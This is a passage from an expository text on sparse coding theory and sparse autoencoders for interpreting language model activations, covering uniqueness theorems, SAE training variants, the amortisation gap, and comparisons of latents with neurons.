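Suppose $p$ atoms have a weighted sum of zero, and take the dot product of this sum with the atom that has the largest weight. The other $p-1$ atoms must cancel that weight, but each can contribute at most $\mu$ times as much. So $(p-1)\mu \ge 1$, which means that the spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$. A code is therefore the unique sparsest one if

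$$\lVert z\rVert_0 < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right).$$

For the three atoms at 120 degrees, $\mu$ is 0.5, and the bound again allows one active feature.

Bruckstein and colleagues also prove that two practical methods find the code under the same condition. One is orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the atom that most reduces the remaining error and then refits all the weights. The other minimises the L1 norm among codes that reproduce $h$ exactly. Finding the code with the fewest nonzero weights is intractable in general, but minimising the L1 norm is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

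Coherence also limits the damage from noise. Suppose a code $z$ with $k$ nonzero weights reproduces $h$ to within an error $\varepsilon$, and the search returns the sparsest code $\hat z$ that does so. If $k$ satisfies the bound above, then

$$\lVert \hat z - z\rVert^2 \le \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{1 - \mu(2k-1)}.$$

With a coherence of 0.1 and three active features, the code can be off by at most about 2.8 times $\varepsilon$.

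The coherence bound is very pessimistic. At a coherence of 0.2, it guarantees uniqueness for only two active features. With 10,240 atoms in 1,280 dimensions, the coherence cannot be lower than 0.026, so the bound cannot cover more than 19 active features.

In practice, sparse coding works with many more active atoms than this bound guarantees. Bruckstein and colleagues generated 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.424. The bound guaranteed recovery for only one active atom, but both methods recovered codes with up to 26. The bound has to hold for the worst possible combination of atoms, while the experiment drew combinations at random. For large random dictionaries with many more atoms than dimensions, L1 minimisation usually succeeds with up to about $d/(2\ln(m/d))$ active atoms. With 128,000 atoms in 1,280 dimensions, this limit is on the order of a hundred.

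The *restricted isometry property* takes into account whole groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property at level $\delta$ for codes with up to $s$ nonzero weights if every such code satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \ \le\ \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \ \le\ (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

In other words, any small group of atoms must be nearly perpendicular. For two of the atoms at 120 degrees, the codes (1, 1) and (1, -1) both have a squared length of 2, but $w_1 + w_2$ has a squared length of 1 and $w_1 - w_2$ has a squared length of 3. Both differ from 2 by half, so the level for pairs is 0.5. For all three atoms it is 1, because the code (1, 1, 1) gives the zero vector.

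If two codes have at most $k$ nonzero weights each, their difference has at most $2k$. So if the property holds for $2k$ weights with $\delta < 1$, different codes always give different activation vectors, and the distance between the vectors is at least $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ times the distance between the codes. Candès and Tao showed that a level of 0.41 for $2k$ weights is enough for L1 minimisation to find every code with $k$ nonzero weights, and to find it approximately when there is noise. L1 minimisation can also succeed when this condition fails. For example, it recovers the one-feature codes for the atoms at 120 degrees, which fail the condition even for $k = 1$.

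The restricted isometry property is hard to check for a given dictionary, but random dictionaries usually have it if $d$ is at least a constant times $k\log(m/k)$. Hillar and Sommer (2011) use this condition in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of atoms $m$ adds only a fixed number of dimensions per active feature, which makes large dictionaries possible. Klindt and colleagues rely on this kind of result when they propose sparse coding for neural networks. If a layer linearly compresses many sparse features into fewer dimensions, a sparse decoder may be able to recover them.

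### When the data also determine the dictionary

In a real network, the dictionary is unknown too. Some ambiguity always remains. For any matrix $P$ that reorders the atoms and any matrix $S$ that rescales them by nonzero amounts,

$$Dz = (DPS)\,(S^{-1}P^\top z),$$

so the data cannot determine the order or scale of the atoms. Fixing their length leaves only the sign undetermined, and requiring nonnegative weights usually settles that as well. None of these changes mixes features, whereas a rotation does.

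A three-dimensional example shows how sparse data can determine the atoms' directions. Suppose there are three atoms, pointing in independent directions, and at most two are active at once. Every activation vector then lies on one of three planes, each containing two of the atoms. Any two of these planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of the atom they share. But if atoms 1 and 3 never occur together, the data cover only two planes, which meet along atom 2. Atoms 1 and 3 could then point in almost any direction within their planes. Finding all three directions therefore requires data with enough different combinations of active atoms.

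Hillar and Sommer extended this reasoning to overcomplete dictionaries. They assume exact data, at most $k$ active atoms per sample, and a dictionary in which no two codes with at most $k$ nonzero weights give the same vector. The proof is short when only one atom is active at a time. Each sample is a multiple of one original atom, and a second dictionary of the same size must also represent the sample as a multiple of a single atom. Two original atoms cannot be multiples of the same new atom, because they would be multiples of each other. So the new atoms match the original ones, up to order and scale.

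For larger $k$, the samples that use a particular set of $k$ atoms lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. If there are enough of these samples, at least $k$ of them must also share a set of $k$ atoms in any alternative dictionary, because the number of possible sets is finite. The atoms in that set then span the same subspace. Intersecting such subspaces gives smaller ones, and eventually the lines along which the individual atoms lie.

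A dictionary of $m$ atoms has $\binom mk$ possible sets of $k$ atoms. Hillar and Sommer proved that $k + 1$ random samples from each set determine the dictionary with probability one. They also proved that some fixed collections of $k\binom mk^2$ codes produce samples that determine any dictionary meeting their condition. With 10 atoms, two of them active at a time, the first result uses 135 samples and the second uses 4,050. But with 10,000 atoms and 50 active at a time, there are more than $10^{135}$ possible sets, so no real dataset could cover them all.

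The recovered codes can be meaningful even if the atoms look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers compressed image patches of 16 by 16 pixels to half their size with a random matrix, then learned a dictionary from the compressed data. The atoms looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated each atom's weights with the original patches, the familiar striped patterns reappeared. With a dictionary learned from a network's activations, researchers may likewise have to look at the inputs that activate an atom to work out what it represents.

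### How much data is enough?

Recovery needs much less data when there are as many atoms as dimensions. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) studied this case in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*. They assume noiseless data, $d$ linearly independent atoms, and features that are each active independently with probability $\theta$. The strengths of active features come from a symmetric distribution without very heavy tails.

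They proved that a constant times $d\log d$ samples is enough, provided $\theta$ is at least $1/d$ and below a fixed constant. With high probability, any other dictionary of the same size either matches the original up to order and scale, or has an atom active on more samples than any original atom. When each sample has about one active feature, no method can succeed with substantially fewer samples, because each feature has to appear at least once. In 1,280 dimensions, seeing every feature takes roughly 9,200 such samples.

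The proof concerns one feature across many samples instead of one sample at a time. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of 100,000 samples. A readout that isolates one feature is nonzero on about 1,000 samples, while a readout that mixes two is nonzero on about 1,990. The sparsest readouts therefore isolate single features.

Spielman and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that looks for readouts with a small L1 norm across the samples. It provably recovers the dictionary when each sample has at most on the order of $\sqrt d$ active features, but it needs on the order of $d^2\log^2 d$ samples. Algorithms of this type fail when samples have more than on the order of $\sqrt{d\log d}$ active features.

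This result shows that sparsity can resolve the rotation problem. If a network has sparse, independent features with perpendicular directions, the data can determine those directions even if they are unrelated to the stored axes. But the proof doesn't cover superposition, because no linear readout can isolate every feature when there are more atoms than dimensions.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, return to overcomplete dictionaries and allow noise. They also require the data to contain fewer combinations of atoms. For each atom, the combinations that include it must have no other atom in common, and every atom must appear in the same number $r$ of combinations. For example, suppose 100 atoms are arranged in a 10 by 10 grid, and each row and each column is one combination. Each atom appears in one row and one column,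 which share no other atom, so these 20 combinations meet the condition, although more than 17 trillion combinations of 10 atoms are possible.

The theorem also requires that, within the combinations that occur, different codes give clearly different vectors, and that each combination has enough varied samples. Suppose a second dictionary with $\bar m$ atoms reproduces every sample to within a small enough error $\varepsilon$, using at most $k$ atoms each time. Then $\bar m$ is at least $m$, and if $\bar m(r-1) < mr$, the second dictionary contains at least

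$$m - (r-1)(\bar m - m)$$

of the original atoms, up to order and scale. The error in each of these atoms is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

In the grid example, $r$ is 2. A dictionary with 110 atoms must contain at least 90 of the 100 original ones, but with 200 atoms the theorem guarantees nothing. So the guarantee gets weaker the more researchers overestimate the number of features, and nobody knows the true number for a language model.

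The dictionary can also satisfy weaker conditions than the earlier theorems require. For example, a dictionary might have six atoms in five dimensions, with five along the axes and the sixth in the direction of $w_1 + w_3 + w_5$. Some pairs of atoms can then produce the same vector as other pairs, since $w_1 + w_3 = c\,w_6 - w_5$ for some scalar $c$. But if the atoms are arranged in order around a circle and only neighbours occur together, atoms 1 and 3 never form a pair, and the data still determine the dictionary.

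One remaining weakness is that the proof requires more than $(k-1)\binom{\bar m}{k}$ samples from each combination, which is manageable only if $k$ is small. Far fewer may be enough, since in small simulations by Garfinkle and Hillar the argument almost always held with a small fraction of that number. They say the number needed is still an open problem.

Most of these theorems assume that someone has already found a dictionary with sufficiently sparse and accurate codes. Dictionary learning is not a convex problem, so training can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. The algorithm of Spielman and colleagues avoids this, but only under their assumptions.

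### Which conditions could fail in a network

The most serious doubt concerns features that depend on one another. Suppose a network represents "dog" only when it also represents "animal", with directions $w_2$ and $w_1$. If their strengths are $b$ and $a$, then for any number $c$,

$$a\,w_1 + b\,w_2 = (a - cb)\,w_1 + b\,(w_2 + c\,w_1).$$

The right-hand side replaces the "dog" direction with a mixture of "dog" and "animal". Both sides usually have the same number of nonzero weights, so an L0 limit does not determine which direction is correct. Requiring nonnegative weights rules out some values of $c$, but not all of them if "animal" is always strongly active when "dog" is. If the two features always occur together in the same proportion, nothing in the data can separate them.

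A *dense* feature, active on almost every input, creates this problem for every other feature. If $w_1$ is always active, any other atom could include some of it without making the codes less sparse. Subtracting the average activation vector removes a feature of constant strength, but not one whose strength varies. Large language models may well have dense features, since some coordinates of the residual stream have extreme values on most inputs.

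A sparse code almost never reproduces a network's activations exactly, and the theorems hold only if the error stays below a limit. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example in which two perpendicular features, each of strength 1, never occur together. A single atom halfway between them reproduces either one with an error of about 0.71. If the error tolerance is at least that large, a dictionary that merges the two features counts as a valid solution. The guarantees therefore don't cover features that are weak compared with the reconstruction error, and many such features could act as noise for the rest.

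The atoms of a trained dictionary may also overlap too much. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that sparse autoencoders usually require nonnegative weights, and that their dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. Such pairs have a coherence close to 1. If the atoms are exactly opposite, the spark is 2, and the classical theorems, which allow negative weights, guarantee nothing for any code with an active feature. The codes could still be unique among nonnegative ones, as they are for two active features at 120 degrees, but showing this requires a separate argument. Nelson and colleagues instead allow negative weights and require near-isometry only for combinations of atoms that occur in the data.

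## How is a dictionary trained on a network's activations?

K-SVD and similar algorithms search for a new sparse code for every data point each time they update the dictionary, which is slow with billions of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this search with an encoder that computes the code in one step and is trained together with the dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) established the method on a small language model, and most later versions are modifications of the one it describes.

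### The training loop

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, whose MLP block has 512 neurons, on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. To get data for the SAE, they ran the model on 40 million passages and saved the neurons' activation vectors for 250 tokens from each. They shuffled these 10 billion vectors so that each batch of 8,192 came from many different passages, then trained the SAE on about 8 billion of them.

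For an activation vector $h$, the SAE computes a code $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b.$$

The vector $b$ starts near the centre of the data, so the code only has to describe how $h$ differs from a typical activation vector. The encoder matrix $E$ has one row per latent, and $c$ holds one bias per latent. The columns of the decoder matrix $D$ are the atoms of the dictionary. Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the average of

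$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

while keeping each column of $D$ at length one.

Take a two-dimensional layer and three latents, with atoms at 120 degrees to one another and the same three directions as the rows of $E$. Let $b$ be (1, 1), every encoder bias −0.2, and $\lambda$ 0.1. The input (3, 1) then goes through these steps:

1. Subtracting $b$ gives (2, 0).
2. The dot products with the rows of $E$ are 2, −1 and −1. Adding the biases gives 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2.
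3. ReLU turns these into the code (1.8, 0, 0).
4. The decoder computes 1.8 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2.8, 1).
5. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.18, so the loss is 0.22.

The slope of the loss with respect to the first latent's value is 2 × (1.8 − 2) + 0.1 = −0.3, so a larger value would reduce the loss. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 therefore raises that latent's bias from −0.2 to −0.17. This change alone reduces the loss to about 0.212, and the same step also adjusts the other parameters. Bricken and colleagues took a million such steps with Adam, averaging the gradient over a batch each time.

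### Four ways to make the code sparse

Later versions mostly change step 3 and the penalty. Suppose an SAE has four latents, and two inputs give them the values (3, 2, 1.2, 0.3) and (1, 0.3, 0.2, −1) before the sparsifying function. Suppose also that values above 0.5 come from features that are present, and smaller ones from interference.

| Version | Code for the first input | Code for the second input | Penalty in the loss |
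|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3, 2, 1.2, 0.3 | 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | L1 norm |
| TopK, $k$ = 2 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0.3, 0, 0 | None |
| BatchTopK, $k$ = 2 | 3, 2, 1.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3, 2, 1.2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Number of active latents |

ReLU lets the interference through. Lowering every bias by 0.3 would remove it but also reduce the strengths of the real features to 2.7, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.7.

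The L1 penalty also makes latent activations too small, an effect called *shrinkage*. If a single latent represents a feature of strength $s$, the loss $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with $\lambda = 1$, where a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.5. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the shrinkage but lets more latents fire. The paper's Gated SAE separately calculates whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first calculation. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, it typically needed half as many active latents as a standard SAE for a comparable reconstruction.

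JumpReLU gets the same separation from a single threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting the rest to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained a separate threshold for each latent and penalised the number of active latents directly. A tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on a given input, so the gradient is zero and gives no training signal. Across many inputs, though, raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off for the few whose values were just above it. Each time the latent switches off, the penalty falls by $\lambda$ and the reconstruction error changes. The training procedure estimates the net effect of these two changes from inputs whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

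TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and needs no penalty, so nothing pushes them towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, checked this by fixing which latents were active in trained SAEs and finding the activations that gave the best reconstruction. The activations tended to rise in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but not in TopK SAEs. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active latents in advance, whereas JumpReLU requires trying several values of $\lambda$.

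TopK's drawback is that it gives every input the same number of latents. In the table, this drops a real feature from the first input and lets interference into the second. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keeps the $nk$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs. One SAE trained this way used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with few latents were the start-of-text marker, which carries little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so the code for one input doesn't depend on the others.

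At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK. BatchTopK also beat TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but its results against JumpReLU on Gemma were mixed. Barez and colleagues conclude that no version is best for every purpose. Better reconstruction also does not necessarily mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with unlimited atoms could place one in every direction and reconstruct any vector with a single active latent, but reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

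### Dead latents

All these versions can end up with dead latents, whose value is zero on every input. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and its parameters get no gradient that could make it fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures.

At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by finding those that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and pointing each one at an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues started training with each latent's encoder and decoder directions aligned, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. In their largest SAE, only 7% of latents were dead.

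### Encoder and decoder directions

Each latent has two directions. Its row of $E$ is the *encoder direction*, which helps determine when the latent is active. Its column of $D$ is the *decoder direction*, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction when the latent is active. Many older autoencoders use the same weights for both, but most SAEs learn them separately.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use different directions to detect and reconstruct a feature, because detecting it requires avoiding interference from other features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second. The dot product with (1, −1.33) is still 1 for the first feature but about 0 for the second. An SAE could therefore use (1, −1.33) to detect the first feature and (1, 0) to reconstruct it. The cosine similarity of these directions,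 which is their dot product after scaling both to length one, is about 0.6.

Bricken and colleagues found this pattern in three latents for different kinds of base64 text, which encodes data as letters and digits. The latents' decoder directions were similar, but their encoder directions were further apart. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, reported a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average of about 0.8 for a set of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B and a much lower average for a set trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

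A decoder direction that matches a known feature is weak evidence that the latent detects it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes TopK latents whose decoder directions match a feature but which almost never activate for it, because other latents have larger values and TopK keeps only the largest.

### The amortisation gap

Changing the encoder directions cannot always remove the interference. When three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, no direction in that plane is perpendicular to two of them. If two of the features are equally active, taking dot products with the atoms and applying a ReLU gives only half of each one's true strength. Searching for the sparsest nonnegative code recovers both strengths exactly.

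The difference between the encoder's code and the best code is the *amortisation gap*. "Amortisation" here means training an encoder once and reusing it, instead of running a search for every input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no encoder made of one matrix multiplication and a ReLU can eliminate the gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. This is true even if a search using the same dictionary could recover every code.

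The example in the plane shows why. Let $A = ED$ be the matrix that turns the true strengths into the values just before the ReLU:

- If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the first value must be 1. So $A_{11} = 1$, and likewise for the other diagonal entries.
- If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the first value is $A_{11} + A_{12}$, which must also be 1. So $A_{12} = 0$.
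- Repeating this for every pair makes all the off-diagonal entries zero, so $A$ must be the identity matrix.
- But the three atoms add up to zero, so $A$ turns the strengths (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0), which the identity matrix does not do.

Biases don't help, because a bias that corrects the answer for one strength makes it wrong for another. The same contradiction arises in higher dimensions whenever there are more atoms than dimensions, because some combination of strengths then makes the atoms cancel out.

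The theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed code, so it doesn't show how large the errors usually are. O'Neill and colleagues measured them on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They matched each latent to a true feature and scored each method by the average correlation between the strengths of the matched pairs. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, one that searched for each input's code separately scored over 10% higher than an SAE. When the methods were given the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and a search that started from the SAE's code scored highest.

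O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small. For each method, they had a language model describe 500 latents, and scored each latent by how well its description predicted which new examples would activate it. The median F1 score, which is 1 if there are no misses or false alarms, was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and the search. The search's score is hard to interpret because they had not optimised the search for data on this scale.

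Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because they worried that a powerful search could recover features the network cannot access. Like the encoder, a transformer's MLP layers read their input with one matrix and one nonlinear function, so an SAE should be about as good as they are at picking out features. O'Neill and colleagues think this encoder is too restrictive, because many rounds of attention and MLP computation produce the activations of a real model. But Bricken and colleagues were worried about which features later layers can read, not how earlier layers computed them. Still, later layers can read a feature in several steps, so the simple encoder may miss features that the model uses. Intervening on a feature would be better evidence of whether the model uses it than either argument.

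Recent results suggest that the encoder is only part of the problem. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept a compressed kind of dictionary fixed and replaced its trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, this closed most of the gap but cut throughput from 1.8 million tokens per second to 13,000. But a better search can't correct an atom that points in the wrong direction. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which searching with an SAE's dictionary still failed to recover the true features. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained with matching pursuit built in reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones, but did worse when researchers used a few latents to predict known properties. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found that the gap is largest when features are correlated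 or hierarchical, as real features probably are.

### Labelling and testing a latent

A trained latent is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers look at inputs that activate it strongly, weakly and not at all. Bricken and colleagues also had the language model Claude 2 write labels from 49 examples per latent, including some with the same tokens in other contexts. To test each label, they had Claude 2 use it to predict the latent's activity on about 60 other examples.

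To test whether the network uses what a latent represents, researchers remove the latent's contribution from the activation vector and run the rest of the model:

$$h' = h - z_j w_j.$$

This leaves everything else in $h$ unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. SAE training uses only the activation vectors, not the model's output, so if removing a latent changes the output in a way that fits its label, that change is independent evidence for the label.

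Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and examined one with 4,096 most closely. Its latent 3450 responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. This share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5, so the label "Arabic script" fits strong activations much better than weak ones.

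The latent also did not fire on some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the") on which another latent for Arabic script did fire. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's value and a simple test for Arabic script was 0.74.

The latent's effects on the output also fit its label. Its decoder direction raises the scores of tokens used to write Arabic script. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text and improved only its predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts. When Bricken and colleagues fixed the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the resulting text fit the label.

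No single neuron responds to Arabic the way the latent does. The latent's decoder direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture. Someone inspecting the neurons one by one would almost certainly have missed the Arabic direction.

This is strong evidence that an SAE can find a meaningful direction that is not an axis. But Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose latents that were easy to analyse, and a computer can easily recognise Arabic characters. People have to rate randomly chosen latents to find out whether typical ones are equally clear.

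### Larger models

In 2024, researchers scaled the method up to leading language models. Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens. When they replaced the activations there with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute, so even a dictionary of that size left out much of what GPT-4 uses to predict text.

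## Are dictionary directions easier to interpret than neurons?

To test whether typical latents are easier to interpret than typical neurons, researchers sample both and score them in the same way, since clear examples such as the Arabic-script latent aren't enough to show this. The first such comparisons, in 2023, found dictionary latents much easier to interpret. Work from 2026 found a smaller gap for MLP neurons, but not for residual stream coordinates.

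### Early comparisons in language models

In 2023, researchers scored directions in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using a prediction test that OpenAI had developed for neurons. GPT-4 described each direction from five text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activation on each token of ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

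In an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, dictionary latents scored higher on interpretability than neurons and random directions. Directions from PCA and ICA scored no higher than neurons, although the first 30 or so principal components were highly interpretable. The dictionary also had 2,048 latents, so its higher score didn't come from having more latents than neurons.

A latent also has an advantage unrelated to its direction. Its bias is usually negative, so its ReLU sets weak activations to zero, which removes noise. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers gave the neurons and random directions a similar bias and ReLU, but their scores barely changed. The latents also stayed ahead without their biases, so their directions made a difference.

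In the residual stream, latents at first scored no higher than the stored coordinates. But the score was flawed, because some coordinates stay high throughout certain passages, such as those made up mostly of numbers. Suppose a coordinate has the values 9, 11, 9 and 11 in one fragment and 0 throughout another. Predicting 10 for every token in the first and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.99, even though the prediction misses all the variation within the first fragment. When the researchers scored strongly activating and random fragments separately, the latents did better than every alternative on both.

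In Bricken and colleagues' study of a one-layer transformer, one team member scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from 11 equal intervals between zero and each unit's maximum activation, not just from the strongest activations. The score, out of 14, combined the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fit both the activating tokens and the tokens the unit promotes.

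The sample contained 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of a latent scored 12. In an automated version of the test, Claude judged from a written explanation whether a unit promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is a large gap, even though the neurons had the advantage of a privileged basis because their values were taken just after a ReLU. But the study had only one human rater, who was also one of the researchers. The researchers also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they never or almost never fired. The model's 512 neurons may not be typical of those in larger models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers.

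### A larger test with people

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested many more people on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting images, and two new images, and chose which of the new images belonged with the first nine. The units were either neurons or dictionary directions, and each participant saw only one kind. The researchers recruited 481 people and analysed the responses of 392.

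| Network | Contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any that barely activate the unit | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments dealt with a flaw in the first. If a contrasting image and one of the new images both showed monkeys, for example, a participant could rule out the new image without noticing what the activating images had in common. The researchers therefore matched the categories of the contrasting images to those of the activating ones, though they judged this only partly successful. The dictionary's advantage in ResNet50 nearly doubled.

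In both networks, people's accuracy on dictionary directions increased with layer depth, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Colin and colleagues built their dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows only nonnegative atoms and weights, rather than with SAEs. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and described the whole layer's activations on those images with ten atoms, so the dictionaries were not overcomplete. Participants saw images for the atom that was most often the strongest of the ten.

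This procedure picks out the most common pattern among images that one neuron already groups together, so it may tend to produce coherent sets. The results are good evidence that a neuron's top images often mix several patterns, and that a combination of neurons can separate them. They are weaker evidence about a dictionary trained on all of a layer's activations, which Colin and colleagues leave to future work.

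ResNet50 looked more interpretable than VGG16 with dictionary directions, but the two looked about equal with neurons. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition, and point out that its dictionary directions are spread over more neurons. However, directions could also be spread this way without any superposition, if they don't line up with the neuron axes.

### Neurons before and after the output matrix

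Another way to compare units is to count how many are needed to account for a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that together produce a behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For instance, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher score than "do".

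Let $m$ be the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers kept its units and fixed all the others at their average values. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 0 with every unit fixed and 3.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. In the reverse test, they fixed only the circuit's units and checked that the model lost the behaviour.

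Earlier comparisons with SAEs treated the coordinates of an MLP block's *output* as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the values just before the output matrix $W_2$ (the down-projection), which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The choice matters because the block's output shares the residual stream's axes, which an engineer can rotate freely, while the nonlinearity privileges the axes of the values before $W_2$.

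An active neuron adds a multiple of one column of $W_2$ to the stream, which has 4,096 dimensions in this model. If the column has length one and no preferred axes, its entries are typically about 1/64 in magnitude. A circuit made of output coordinates would then need most of the 4,096 to keep that neuron's effect, while a circuit made of neurons needs one. So an SAE that beats the output coordinates has only beaten axes that, under the rotation argument, there was no reason to expect to be meaningful. To show that a dictionary improves on the model's own units, researchers have to compare it with the neurons before $W_2$.

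Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose the units. When they estimated each unit's effect with integrated gradients, the usual method, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. With a newer method called RelP, neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as SAE circuits, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results in both tests. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with simpler ones that give the same result on the current input, then multiplies the change in a unit's value by the slope of $m$. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

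A small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has only one meaning. A neuron that responded to both plural nouns and chemical formulas would appear to respond only to plural nouns in this test, because the sentences contain no chemical formulas.

A case study gives more direct evidence about meaning. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 important neurons on this question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model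 name the state instead of its capital. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, so we can't tell how clear the other 234 are.

A broader search suggests that small groups of neurons account for only part of what a model does. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were repeatedly important together across ten million prompts. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". They measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that are important on many kinds of prompt, gave only 0.053.

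On new prompts, though, such groups explained the contribution of at least one layer only 10.3% of the time, and of at least twelve layers 3.3% of the time. The search may have missed some groups, so the other predictions may not all depend on larger sets of neurons.

### Transcoder latents that match neurons

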